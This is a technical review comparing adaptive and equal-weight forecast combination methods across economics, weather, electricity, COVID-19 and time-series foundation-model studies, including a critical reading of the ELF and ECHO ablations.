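AdaHedge, the form of exponential weighting that tunes its own learning rate, beat the equal average in all 16 pools, by 19% to 42%. Following the leader beat the equal average in 14. It failed to do so in two pools where the training penalty varied but the fading of old inputs did not. In one of them, following the leader had an error of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the equal average.

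The four-quarter rule, which uses the most recent losses, gained at most 5% over the equal average. That was very little of the available gain, while methods that used the whole record and could concentrate their weights recovered a lot of it. The rule's small gain doesn't show that recent losses are useless, because its weights are based on inverse errors and stay close to equal unless some forecasters are far better than others.

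The puzzle doesn't apply here partly because of which networks were in the pool. When the training penalty varied, a fifth of the networks had such a strong penalty that their forecasts collapsed towards zero. An equal average has to include these networks, whereas an adaptive rule can drop them. The study connects its results to Elliott and Liao's finding about discarding forecasters. But adaptive weights also did well when the networks differed only in their random parameters, so the deliberately poor settings can't explain the whole gain.

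The equal average was also a weak static comparator. The study generated each pool 100 times, used data from before 2008 to choose one network from each pool, and kept that network throughout. This fixed choice had a lower mean error than the equal average for all 16 types of pool. Depending on the type of pool, AdaHedge's mean error was 2% to 30% lower than that of the fixed choice, and AdaHedge beat it in 50% to 100% of the repetitions. The adaptive methods were still better on average, but by a smaller margin than against the equal average. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on a lucky set of networks, but they all used the same 48 quarters, so they provide little evidence about other periods.

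In the same study, AdaHedge's weights moved differently in different pools of networks. In one pool, they stayed very close to equal until the second quarter of 2010, when a ranking of the networks began to emerge, but it never settled. In another, the top network had more than 30% of the weight by early 2009, and the weights soon settled with over 80% on five networks. The final errors were nevertheless similar, at 0.56 and 0.53. This suggests that the stability of the weights doesn't indicate how accurate the forecasts are. It doesn't show that the path of the weights hardly matters, because the two pools contained different types of network, so the study wasn't comparing two weighting rules on the same forecasts.

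Adaptive weights help less with some sets of economic models. In the Loss Discounting Framework's tests, described earlier, they beat the equal average on exchange rates, but on inflation they did slightly worse than an equal average of the two models that had recently performed best.

### Temperature over India

Weather services score forecasts every day in many places, so the record grows much faster than in economics. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined five systems that forecast temperature over India 12 to 72 hours ahead. Each system issues an ensemble of 16 to 64 possible outcomes. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measured here in degrees, and lower is better.

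The method, VT-MOS, assigns weights to mixtures of forecasters instead of to individual forecasters. It creates many mixtures by drawing random sets of fixed weights, for example 40% on the first system, 25% on the second and the rest on the others. It then computes the total loss each mixture would have had and gives the mixture a weight that decreases exponentially with that loss. The final forecast combines the mixtures' forecasts through a formula that is not a weighted average.

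This makes the best fixed mixture the natural comparator. If temperatures always lie between $a$ and $b$, the regret against the best fixed mixture of $N$ forecasters after $T$ forecasts is at most

$$\frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\,\ln T+C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$. The proof resembles the one for slow weights, in which each of the $K$ forecasters starts with a share of $1/K$ and the bound includes the logarithm of $K$. There are infinitely many mixtures, so no single one has a starting share. But mixtures very close to the best one have almost the same total loss. A neighbourhood whose width shrinks like $1/T$ is small enough for this, and it holds a starting share proportional to $T^{-(N-1)}$. Taking the logarithm gives $(N-1)\ln T$.

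The gradient trick's bound against the same comparator grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The new bound grows more slowly with the length of the record but faster with the number of forecasters. It relies on a curvature property that CRPS and squared error have but absolute error lacks.

The guarantee is still weak for realistic numbers. With five forecasters, a temperature range of 50 degrees and 731 daily forecasts, the first term alone allows a regret of 0.90 degrees per forecast. The method's total CRPS, which is the best mixture's CRPS plus the regret, was 0.515.

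The test covered 2024 and 2025. The static methods in the comparison included the equal average and a U-Net, a neural network trained on data from 2019 to 2022 to weight the forecasting systems. The U-Net's parameters stay fixed after training, but the weights it produces can still vary with the forecasts and the location.

| Method | CRPS |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the U-Net as a sixth forecaster | 0.503 |
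| VT-MOS | 0.515 |
| Exponential weighting of single forecasters (Vovk's method) | 0.537 |
| U-Net alone | 0.541 |
| Best single system (FCN3, from NVIDIA) | 0.583 |
| Equal average | 0.699 |
| Worst single system | 1.193 |

VT-MOS had 26% less error than the equal average, but the equal average was easy to beat, as it was with the neural networks. Three of the five systems had errors above 1.0, and the equal average did worse than either of the other two alone. VT-MOS had only 5% less error than the U-Net. That comparison also somewhat favours VT-MOS, the adaptive method, because forecasts from one of the five systems, Google's FGN, began only in 2022, which left the U-Net little FGN data to train on.

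A forecaster's own loss can be a poor guide to how much it contributes to a mixture. FGN's CRPS was 1.015, far worse than FCN3's, but when Dhanuka and colleagues removed one system at a time, FGN and FCN3 consistently contributed the most. A rule that scores each system alone would give FGN little weight, which may be part of the reason why weighting mixtures beat Vovk's method by 4%.

Combining the two approaches worked best, although it reduced the error of VT-MOS by only 2%. The U-Net can learn lasting patterns from several years of data, and the online weights can correct it when those patterns change. The combined method had the lowest cumulative regret against the best fixed mixture, and its regret grew slowly over the two years. It therefore came close to the performance of the best fixed weights, which could only be known afterwards, but did not beat them.

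The ranking was similar for the French temperature forecasts of Pfitzner and colleagues. Exponential weighting clearly beat the equal average, and the best fixed mixture in hindsight was slightly better than exponential weighting.

### Electricity demand

Electricity companies also have long records, and their forecasters can be useful at different times. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2013) combines forecasts of the next day's consumption, hourly for Slovakia and half-hourly for France. A specialised forecaster issues a forecast only under certain conditions, so the set of active forecasters changes over time. The combiner shares the weight among the active forecasters and leaves the others' standing unchanged until they return.

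They adapted fixed share to this setting and tested it alongside exponential weighting. The combinations lowered the mean squared error and were more robust to occasional large errors, which matter to a grid operator because one large error can be much more expensive than several small ones. Specialisation gives adaptive rules an unusual advantage because part of the change in relative skill is known in advance and doesn't have to be inferred from losses.

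Other electricity studies are hard to relate to the puzzle because they used different benchmarks. Kim and colleagues measured their gains in seven load zones against the grid operators' own forecasts. Drobac and colleagues compared their combination for French demand with the best single window length. A gain over one forecaster may come simply from averaging, so an equal average of the same forecasts might have achieved much of it.

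### COVID-19 cases and deaths

In an epidemic, the best forecaster changes quickly, which makes adaptive weights attractive, but the record is short, which makes them risky. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) used the Hub's data to compare equal weights with weights based on past performance.

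Each team forecast cases or deaths one to four weeks ahead and gave several quantiles, such as the value that the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. The static ensemble used for comparison was the equally weighted median of all teams' forecasts at each quantile. The Hub had switched from the mean to the median in July 2020 because software errors or unusual input data occasionally made some teams' forecasts wildly wrong. The equally weighted mean and median usually scored about the same, but the mean sometimes failed badly.

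The trained ensemble used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. It gave team $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\theta r_k}$, where $r_k$ is the team's error over those weeks relative to a simple baseline. This is a fast weight with $\theta$ in place of the learning rate. Every week, the ensemble chose the $\theta$ that would have given the best combined forecasts over the same window. If equal weights had been best among the ten, $\theta$ would be zero. The ensemble's forecast was the weighted median of the ten teams' forecasts.

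During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained ensemble beat the equal median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then stopped changing the method and tracked its performance from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, it still beat the equal median in nearly every week. For cases, it did much worse than the equal median, with an average error score higher by about 2,400 weekly cases per state.

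Training made the ensemble overshoot less at the peaks in deaths but more at the peaks in cases, because the forecasts available for each were different. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so good models could predict a turn in deaths, and a few teams were consistently among the best. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the teams with the best recent scores were often those that extended the current trend, a method that fails when the trend turns.

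In two episodes, for example, the trained ensemble increased a model's weight just as that model's accuracy fell sharply. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise of the Omicron wave, but it then overshot near the peak.

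A shorter window would not obviously have helped. Ray and colleagues calculated the weights that would have been best for each week in hindsight and found that they were only weakly related from one week to the next. When the relation is that weak, past losses are not a good guide at any memory length. They had also varied the window length during development and found no strong or consistent gains.

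In the test, the ensemble learned only from data as they stood on each forecast date, because later corrections could change which teams appeared to be best. Using the corrected figures would have made the trained ensemble look better than it could have been in practice.

The Hub therefore treated the two outcomes differently. It adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021, and in January 2022 it began to limit any one team's weight. Ray and colleagues recommend the equally weighted median when the teams' relative performance is unstable.

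## Tests on foundation-model forecasts

Foundation models often forecast series with tens of thousands of time steps, so a combiner has far more outcomes to learn from than it would with an economic survey or an epidemic. The usual design combines a frozen foundation model with a forecaster trained on the series itself. If the error falls, the reason could be the new forecaster, the averaging or the changing weights. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) places ELF among the methods that adapt a model during use and describes their central difficulty as tracking real changes without reacting to noise.

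### Lower error in 129 comparisons

Lee and colleagues tested the full ELF system on five foundation models. TTM, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were pretrained on large collections of time series, and VisionTS on images. Four of the nine datasets come from two electricity transformers, with hourly readings in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and 15-minute readings in ETTm1 and ETTm2. The other five cover weather (two datasets), solar power, electricity consumption and road traffic. The models forecast 30, 96 and 336 steps ahead. TimesFM's pretraining data included the electricity consumption and traffic datasets, so Lee's team left out those six results, leaving 129 comparisons.

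ELF lowered the MASE in all 129. Lee and colleagues make the same claim of improvement in every experiment in the abstract of the conference version. The reductions vary a lot:

| Foundation model | Mean reduction in MASE | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 4.1% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| TimesFM | 8.7% | 0.6% | 51.6% |
| VisionTS | 10.0% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| Chronos | 10.0% | 1.3% | 31.7% |
| Moirai | 13.2% | 1.5% | 29.2% |

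TTM was generally the most accurate model without ELF and gained the least from it. ELF also made the models more similar in accuracy. On the larger weather dataset at a horizon of 336, their MASEs ranged from 1.58 to 3.08 without ELF and from 1.49 to 1.58 with it, and TimesFM went from worst to best. The experiments used the "tiny" version of Chronos and the "small" version of Moirai, so larger versions might have gained less.

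### What the linear forecaster does alone

Much of the improvement comes from having a second forecaster that has learned from the series. Used alone, ELF's linear forecaster had a lower MASE than TTM in 18 of the 27 combinations of dataset and horizon. TTM with ELF beat both in all 27, but its average advantage over whichever was better was only 2.1%, about half its advantage over TTM.

The linear forecaster is the same whichever foundation model it is paired with, so we can also compare it with the other combinations. In 11 of the 129 cases, ten of them with Moirai, the linear forecaster alone did better than the combination, by up to 1.8%. On electricity consumption at a horizon of 30, Moirai had a MASE of 1.225, the linear forecaster 0.930 and the combination 0.937. ELF cut Moirai's error by 24% there. Dropping Moirai altogether would have cut it slightly more, but nobody could have known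 that at the start.

Fine-tuning, an alternative to combining forecasts, continues the foundation model's training on new data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned TTM at every update on the four transformer datasets. Each update took about 15 minutes on two CPUs, compared with 0.38 seconds for ELF. The average MASE was 1.746 with fine-tuning, 1.673 with ELF and 1.704 without any adaptation. Since fine-tuning made TTM worse on average, outperforming it is only weak evidence that ELF works well. Fine-tuning only once, after 2,000 time steps, raised the error in all 12 tests.

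### How much an equal average achieves

To isolate the effect of the weighting rule, Lee's team kept the same pairs of forecasters and replaced the ELF-Weighter with equal weights, the slow weight alone, or the fast weight alone. The table gives MASEs averaged over the foundation models.

| Dataset and horizon | Foundation models alone | Equal average | Slow only | Fast only | Full ELF | Share of gain from equal average |
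|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 30 | 1.080 | 1.026 | 1.027 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 98% |
| ETTh1, 30 | 0.951 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 88% |
| ETTm2, 30 | 0.888 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 76% |
| Electricity, 30 | 1.021 | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.892 | 76% |
| Traffic, 30 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.757 | 52% |
| Weather, 30 | 1.053 | 0.925 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 64% |
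| Weather, 336 | 2.105 | 1.763 | 1.542 | 1.537 | 1.537 | 60% |

The last column shows the equal average's improvement over the foundation models as a share of full ELF's improvement. On ETTh1 this is (0.951 − 0.909)/(0.951 − 0.903), or 88%. Over all 27 combinations of dataset and horizon, the mean share is about 78%, so most of the improvement doesn't require past losses.

Full ELF was on average 2.9% better than equal weights across all 27 combinations, but never more than 0.7% better on ETTh1, ETTh2 or solar power. Lee and colleagues conclude that equal weights perform poorly in most cases, which is fair for weather and traffic but not for the other three datasets.

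Equal weights are a worse choice when one forecaster is clearly better than the other. On the traffic data at a horizon of 30, the linear forecaster's MASE was 32% higher than Chronos's but 9% lower than VisionTS's. The two pairs therefore need different weights, and equal weights suit neither. Someone who knew this in advance could have set a different fixed weight for each pair, but ELF is meant for series with no earlier data to fit one on.

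The largest advantage, 12.8%, came on the weather data at a horizon of 336, where TimesFM had a MASE of 3.084 and the linear forecaster 1.568. The published averages do not include TimesFM's result with equal weights, but bounds can be calculated from them. Because MASE is convex, TimesFM's figure is at most 2.33, the average of the two losses. The same argument gives upper limits for the other four pairs, and since all five average 1.763, TimesFM's figure must be at least about 1.96. With ELF it was 1.49, so this pair accounts for between two fifths and three quarters of the total difference between equal and adaptive weights in that row.

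How badly TimesFM failed depends on the measure. Lee's team repeated the main experiment with the root mean squared scaled error, the squared-error counterpart of MASE, and ELF again lowered the error in every comparison. By this measure, TimesFM scored 1.767 on the same weather test, almost the same as VisionTS, and ELF reduced its error by 12%, compared with 52% under MASE.

### Slow, fast and merged weights

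Compared with the equal average, the slow weight alone lowered the MASE by 2.6% on average, the fast weight alone by 2.7% and the merged weight by 2.9%. Switching from equal to adaptive weights therefore lowered the error about ten times as much as switching among the three adaptive weights.

According to Lee and colleagues, the full scheme is at least as good as either part alone. Their table has two exceptions, both on ETTm1, where the fast weight alone had a MASE of 0.921 against the full scheme's 0.922 at a horizon of 96, and 1.145 against 1.146 at 336. These differences are negligible. To three decimals, the two tied in 18 of 27 cases, and the full scheme was better in seven, mostly by negligible amounts.

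Six of those seven were on electricity consumption and traffic, the datasets with the most series and the only ones on which the slow weight beat the fast one. The fast weight may shift too little toward the better forecaster there. With η = 0.5 and a six-loss window, the average gap of 0.295 between Moirai and the linear forecaster on electricity would still leave Moirai with 29% of the weight. But the gap was slightly larger on ETTm1, where the fast weight did as well as the full scheme, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the result.

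It is also unclear how the merge step beat both of its inputs on traffic. The slow and fast weights had nearly the same average loss, 0.763 and 0.764, so on a typical series the merge weight β would have stayed close to one half. The gain could then come from averaging the two weights, one cautious and one decisive. Alternatively, β may have moved far from one half on individual series, favoring the better rule for each. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.73 over the 87 updates in this dataset takes a loss difference of 0.023 per update, which is plausible for some of the 862 series. The ablation did not include a version with β fixed at one half, which would distinguish these explanations.

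The fast weight beat the slow weight most clearly on ETTm2, by 1.2% at a horizon of 30. On ETTh2, which has hourly readings from the same electrical transformer, the difference was 0.1%. A window of six updates covers 1,200 time steps, which is 50 days of hourly data but 12.5 days of 15-minute data. The shorter period may capture changes that 50 days would average out. The 15-minute series also has four times as many updates, so the slow weight builds up a larger total and takes longer to reverse.

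Some of the fast weight's advantage probably does not come from recency. On ETTh2 at horizons of 96 and 336, the equal average beat the slow weight, and the fast weight was at most 0.003 better than the equal average. The fast weight's pull towards equality could explain most of its advantage over the slow weight there. On ETTm2, the equal average was clearly worse than the slow weight, so moving all the way to equality would not have helped, though a partial move might have. The control described earlier would show how much recency adds, because it uses the whole history but limits that history's influence to that of six losses. Nobody has run it on these forecasts.

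Lee's team also used the same untuned learning rate, 0.5, for both the fast and slow weights, which raises a similar doubt. A different learning rate for the slow weight could easily erase a difference of 0.3%.

Lee's team varied the update interval for TTM on ETTh2 and ETTm1 and found that more frequent updates generally helped. Each update refits the linear forecaster and recomputes the weights, so the benefit may have come mainly from a better forecaster.

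### ELF on a newer foundation model

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ECHO, reran ELF with matured outcomes. They paired it with TimesFM 2.5, a later version of one of the original five models, and kept ELF's published settings. The table gives the squared errors for each standardised dataset at a horizon of 64 steps. Correction B, one of ECHO's two components, adds an estimate of the foundation model's error to its forecast.

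| Dataset | TimesFM 2.5 alone | With ELF | Change with ELF | With correction B | Full ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.355 | 0.342 | −3.7% | 0.364 | 0.346 |
| ETTh2 | 0.257 | 0.247 | −3.9% | 0.249 | 0.242 |
| ETTm1 | 0.280 | 0.276 | −1.4% | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| ETTm2 | 0.148 | 0.146 | −1.4% | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| Weather | 0.135 | 0.133 | −1.5% | 0.122 | 0.124 |
| Exchange rates | 0.059 | 0.067 | +14% | 0.070 | 0.056 |

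ELF improved forecasts on five datasets but worsened them on the sixth, exchange rates. Before this test, it had improved every forecast. If each dataset counts equally, the average percentage change is about zero, because the worse result on exchange rates cancels the five gains.

The gains were even smaller in absolute error, the measure closest to the MASE that ELF uses to set its weights. Absolute error fell by at most 0.5% on the five datasets and rose by 9% on exchange rates. With the original TimesFM, ELF had reduced the MASE by 1% to 10% on the transformer datasets at a horizon of 96. TimesFM 2.5 may leave less room for improvement, but the two tests also differ in horizon, test period and when ELF could use outcomes.

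Exchange rates are hard for any forecaster that has to learn patterns from the series. Correction B, which is also a linear model fitted to past data, did even worse on them than ELF. Ada-Y, which learns a correction from the foundation model's forecast alone, left the error at 0.059, but it also changed the error by less than 1% on every other dataset. ELF's update schedule probably increased its error. On daily data, updating every 200 steps keeps the weights fixed for 200 days at a time, and a fast weight that stays near one half gives a poor forecaster considerable influence even after the update.

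Zhang's team also gave ELF's linear forecaster the foundation model's forecast as an extra input. This left the squared error unchanged on four datasets and raised it slightly on two, including ETTh2 (from 0.247 to 0.250). Their comparison did not include ORCA, which Dai and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026. Like correction B, ORCA learns the foundation model's errors from both the recent series and the model's forecast.

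### TempRA against fixed weights

An equal average is the simplest static ensemble, but not always the most accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared TempRA, ECHO's weighting method, with fixed weights chosen on validation data. Both combined the same two corrected forecasts, so any difference in error comes from the weights. The table gives squared errors for TimesFM 2.5 and for Chronos-2, another recent foundation model.

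| Dataset | TimesFM 2.5, fixed weights | TimesFM 2.5, TempRA | Chronos-2, fixed weights | Chronos-2, TempRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.355 | 0.348 |
| ETTh2 | 0.243 | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| ETTm1 | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| ETTm2 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| Weather | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.128 |
| Exchange rates | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Average | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
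| Average without exchange rates | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.227 |

TempRA lowered the average squared error by 0.81% for TimesFM 2.5 and 0.84% for Chronos-2, but both results depend heavily on the exchange rates. Without them, TempRA's error was 0.2% lower for TimesFM 2.5 and 1.3% higher for Chronos-2. Each method won six of the 12 tests.

Adaptive weights can prevent the kind of failure seen on the exchange-rate data, where fixed weights did worse than no correction at all, by 8% for TimesFM 2.5 and 40% for Chronos-2. For TimesFM 2.5, correction A, which uses similar stretches of the past, had an error of 0.056, and correction B had an error of 0.070. The fixed weights, chosen on validation data, must have relied too much on correction B, while TempRA matched correction A's error. An average over six datasets hides this benefit because it combines one large gain with several small losses.

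TempRA did better on absolute error. Even with the exchange rates excluded, its average absolute error was 0.6% lower than that of fixed weights for TimesFM 2.5 and 1.9% lower for Chronos-2. For Chronos-2, it reduced typical errors but increased squared error, which suggests that it made a few large misses worse.

The full ECHO system lowered the squared error for all 45 combinations of five foundation models and nine datasets. As with ELF, this result gives little information about the effect of the weights. On TimesFM 2.5, the full system beat the better of the two corrections by at most 2% on any dataset, and it was slightly worse than correction B on ETTm2 and weather.

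### Other recent comparisons

Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam tested their variant of exponential weighting on 41 systems submitted to M4, a large forecasting competition. They divided the series by frequency and by how much the systems disagreed, which gave nine tests. One of the three versions of their method had the lowest error in five tests, other rules based on past losses in three, and the median, a static rule, in one. The equal average was never in the top three.

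These wins provide little evidence about performance under changing conditions, because each new case was a different series. The weights could reflect which systems were better across the competition, but not whether a system's skill had changed over time.

A second set of tests followed individual series of traffic, electricity and solar power through time, with weights based on the five latest forecast windows. The new method had the lowest squared error on all three, 0.5%, 0.3% and 1.8% below the best competing rule's. No static rule made the top five, so the new method's error was at least 5%, 1% and 5% lower than any static rule's. However, the pool for the two hourly datasets contained simple forecasts, such as repeating the latest value for up to two days, and an equal average has to include them. Pools of only foundation models and trained forecasters rarely vary that much in accuracy.

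*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses far more data, testing 33 combination methods on 50 datasets. Methods that learn how to combine forecasts did significantly better than simple aggregation. This is evidence against using the equal average by default. It is not evidence that weights should keep changing, because a method can learn from past data and then stay fixed.

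A different approach sets the weights from the current series instead of past losses. *REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. A program first describes the recent series in words and numbers, including its trend, seasonality and noise. It then retrieves similar stretches from the training data and the weights that would have been best for them. The language model writes out its reasoning and assigns each forecaster a percentage weight. It learns first by imitating the weights that were best in hindsight, then from rewards for a low squared error of the combined forecast.

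The REATS team reports lower errors than competing ensembles on eight benchmarks, including when the forecasters are foundation models. Its weighting rule can respond to a new pattern before any outcome arrives, but it needs training data in which the same forecasters did well on similar patterns. It has no regret bound to limit the extra error when this no longer holds.

### Few independent datasets

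The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four of ELF's nine datasets come from two electrical transformers, so there are only seven separate data sources. The three horizons reuse the same outcomes, and the five foundation models are all combined with the same linear forecaster. Zhang's team and Kim and colleagues also used the four transformer datasets, the latter to test a combiner that uses matured losses. A feature of these series that favours one weighting rule would therefore affect the results of several papers.

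Neither the ELF ablation nor the comparison of TempRA with fixed weights includes a significance test. The ELF table gives a plus-or-minus value for each average, but these values match twice the standard deviation across the foundation models, so they measure how much the models differ rather than how much the result might change on new data.

As a rough check, full ELF beat the slow weight alone on all seven sources when results are averaged over horizons. If neither had an advantage, one or the other would win all seven only about 1.6% of the time, so the merge step's gain over a slow weight is probably real on data like these, even though it averages only 0.3%. Full ELF beat the fast weight alone on electricity and traffic and tied with it on the other five, which is too little evidence to say which is better.

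Zhang's team measured one source of random variation by training correction A with three random seeds. The standard deviation of ECHO's squared error stayed below 1.4% of its mean in all but one case. They did not report how the gap between TempRA and fixed weights varied between seeds. That gap may vary less than the errors, since both rules combine the same forecasts. But without the exchange rates, the gap is only 0.2% for TimesFM 2.5, and fixed weights do better for Chronos-2.
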